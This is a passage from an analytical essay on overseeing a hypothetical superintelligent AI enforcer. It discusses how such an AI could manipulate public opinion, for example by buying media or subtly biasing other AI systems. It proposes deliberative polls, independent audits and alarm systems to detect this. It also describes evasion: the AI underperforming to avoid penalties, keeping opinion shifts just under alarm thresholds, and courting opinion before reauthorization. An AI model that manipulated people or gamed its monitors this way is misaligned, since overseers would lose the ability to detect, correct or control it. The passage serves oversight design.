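The enforcer could also influence people's preferences indirectly. The post's author would consider letting it earn resources in the world economy, and with a large fortune it could buy media companies. It might also closely oversee the training of other powerful AI systems, which billions of people could be using every day. It could then influence what those systems told people, even if it never spoke to the public itself.

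An AI enforcer could bias what people read by making a small change to another AI system. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X in which Grok, an AI model, explains other people's posts. They tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and Grok supported the pro-life posts more often. The bias came mainly from one guideline in X's instructions, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they found no statistically significant bias. An enforcer would therefore need a strict rule limiting its audits of other systems to dangerous capabilities, and someone else would need to inspect those audits.

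### Independent measurement

Separate institutions could measure public opinion, choose the baseline and set the penalty, so that the enforcer controlled none of these. European law provides a partial model. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to elections and civic debate, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. But Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law would probably not prevent the biases they found. For instance, the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence votes, but a tool that explains posts has a different stated purpose. Rules for an enforcer would therefore have to cover its effects as well as its intended purpose.

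Independent bodies could also use a baseline that doesn't require a world without the enforcer. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Organizers compare participants' opinions before and after. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI influences political views. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six language models, either about proposals from earlier deliberative polls or, in a control group, about travel.

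Across the 65 proposals, average opinions tended to change in the same direction after the policy conversations as they had after deliberation, a pattern not seen in the control group. But the spread of opinions increased by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after the policy conversations, whereas it had fallen after deliberation. The increase did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Still, an AI system could pass a test of average opinion and affect polarization differently than deliberation does.

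An independent body could run deliberative polls every year on war, borders and the enforcer's powers. If the general public's views moved steadily one way while those of informed panels moved the other, investigators would have a specific discrepancy to explain. But the panel members and experts would also have lived under the enforcer, so the polls could miss influence that had reached everyone. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll on it.

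Auditors would also have weaker tools than the system they were auditing. An independent auditor would want a comparable ASI that isn't aligned with the night watchman, but the night watchman is supposed to prevent anyone from having one. The post's variant with checks and balances could help, because one system would choose actions, another would verify that they were within the mandate, and a third would carry them out. Rost likewise concludes that a workable proposal would need several systems that check one another. But if one developer trained all of them, they might share blind spots.

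Separate American and Chinese systems would give each country a strong motive to expose the other's manipulation, but each might also tolerate influence that favored its own side. The post leaves open how the two systems would settle their disagreements.

### Opinion about the enforcer's own mandate

Designers could reserve the tightest limits for opinions about the enforcer itself, such as whether to retire it or give it new powers. Its conflict of interest is clearest on those questions, and there are few enough to poll often. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues say that a difference between a model's influence and the results of deliberation may be especially concerning if it materially benefits the company that makes the model.

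A strict limit on induced preference shifts would penalize the enforcer for doing its job well. Suppose support for keeping it rises from 50% to 70% because it has prevented wars for ten years. This is a large induced shift, but people have a good reason for it. The enforcer could avoid the penalty by performing worse or by persuading people that it had achieved little.

Even deserved popularity could be dangerous if nothing limits the AI's mandate. Rost describes how legislatures might see a superintelligent authority succeed at one task and voluntarily give it another. Each decision would be democratic, but together they could leave human institutions with little to do. Rost suggests constitutional rigidity, such as making the mandate difficult to expand even when most people want to expand it. A waiting period of several years or a requirement for very large majorities would protect the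 mandate's limits without anyone having to determine why opinion had changed.

Rost's conditions also include regular reauthorization. If the enforcer loses its authority unless all five powers renew it, it can no longer keep that authority with the support of only one. But it then benefits from favorable opinion in all five countries before every renewal. In general, giving people more power over the enforcer also increases what it could gain by influencing them.

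### Using the measure as an alarm

The measurement could also serve only as an alarm. Independent bodies would compare public opinion with several baselines and investigate large differences, but nobody would use the results to train the enforcer. Hewitt and colleagues recommend using their benchmark this way, with each large difference investigated individually. They advise against making it a training target, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll does.

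A poor baseline is less of a problem for an alarm than for a penalty. If the forecast fails to predict an independence movement, the alarm leads to an unnecessary inquiry but doesn't reward the enforcer for suppressing the movement. People can also consider evidence that a formula leaves out, such as the enforcer's messages, its purchases and the timing of its reports.

False alarms could still make the system useless. Suppose an agency checks 40 political questions every month, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That gives 40 × 12 × 0.01 = 4.8 false alarms a year, or 48 in a decade. If the enforcer secretly tries to influence opinion once in that decade, and the agency has an 80% chance of noticing, investigators will probably see one real case among about 50 alarms. Checking only three questions about the enforcer's mandate would reduce false alarms to between three and four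 per decade, but the agency would miss influence on any other subject.

The alarm also needs to trigger a response that doesn't require consensus, since otherwise a country that had benefited from the influence could block it. Shutting the enforcer down at once might leave the world unprotected, so its overseers would hesitate to do it. They could instead agree in advance that an alarm automatically freezes any expansion of the enforcer's powers, while routine peacekeeping continues until an inquiry is complete.

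Even if it weren't trained on the measure, a capable enforcer might learn how the alarm works and avoid setting it off. If a shift of two points triggered an inquiry, it could keep shifts to one and a half, or influence people on questions the agency didn't ask. So the alarm would be most useful for detecting accidental influence and clumsy manipulation.
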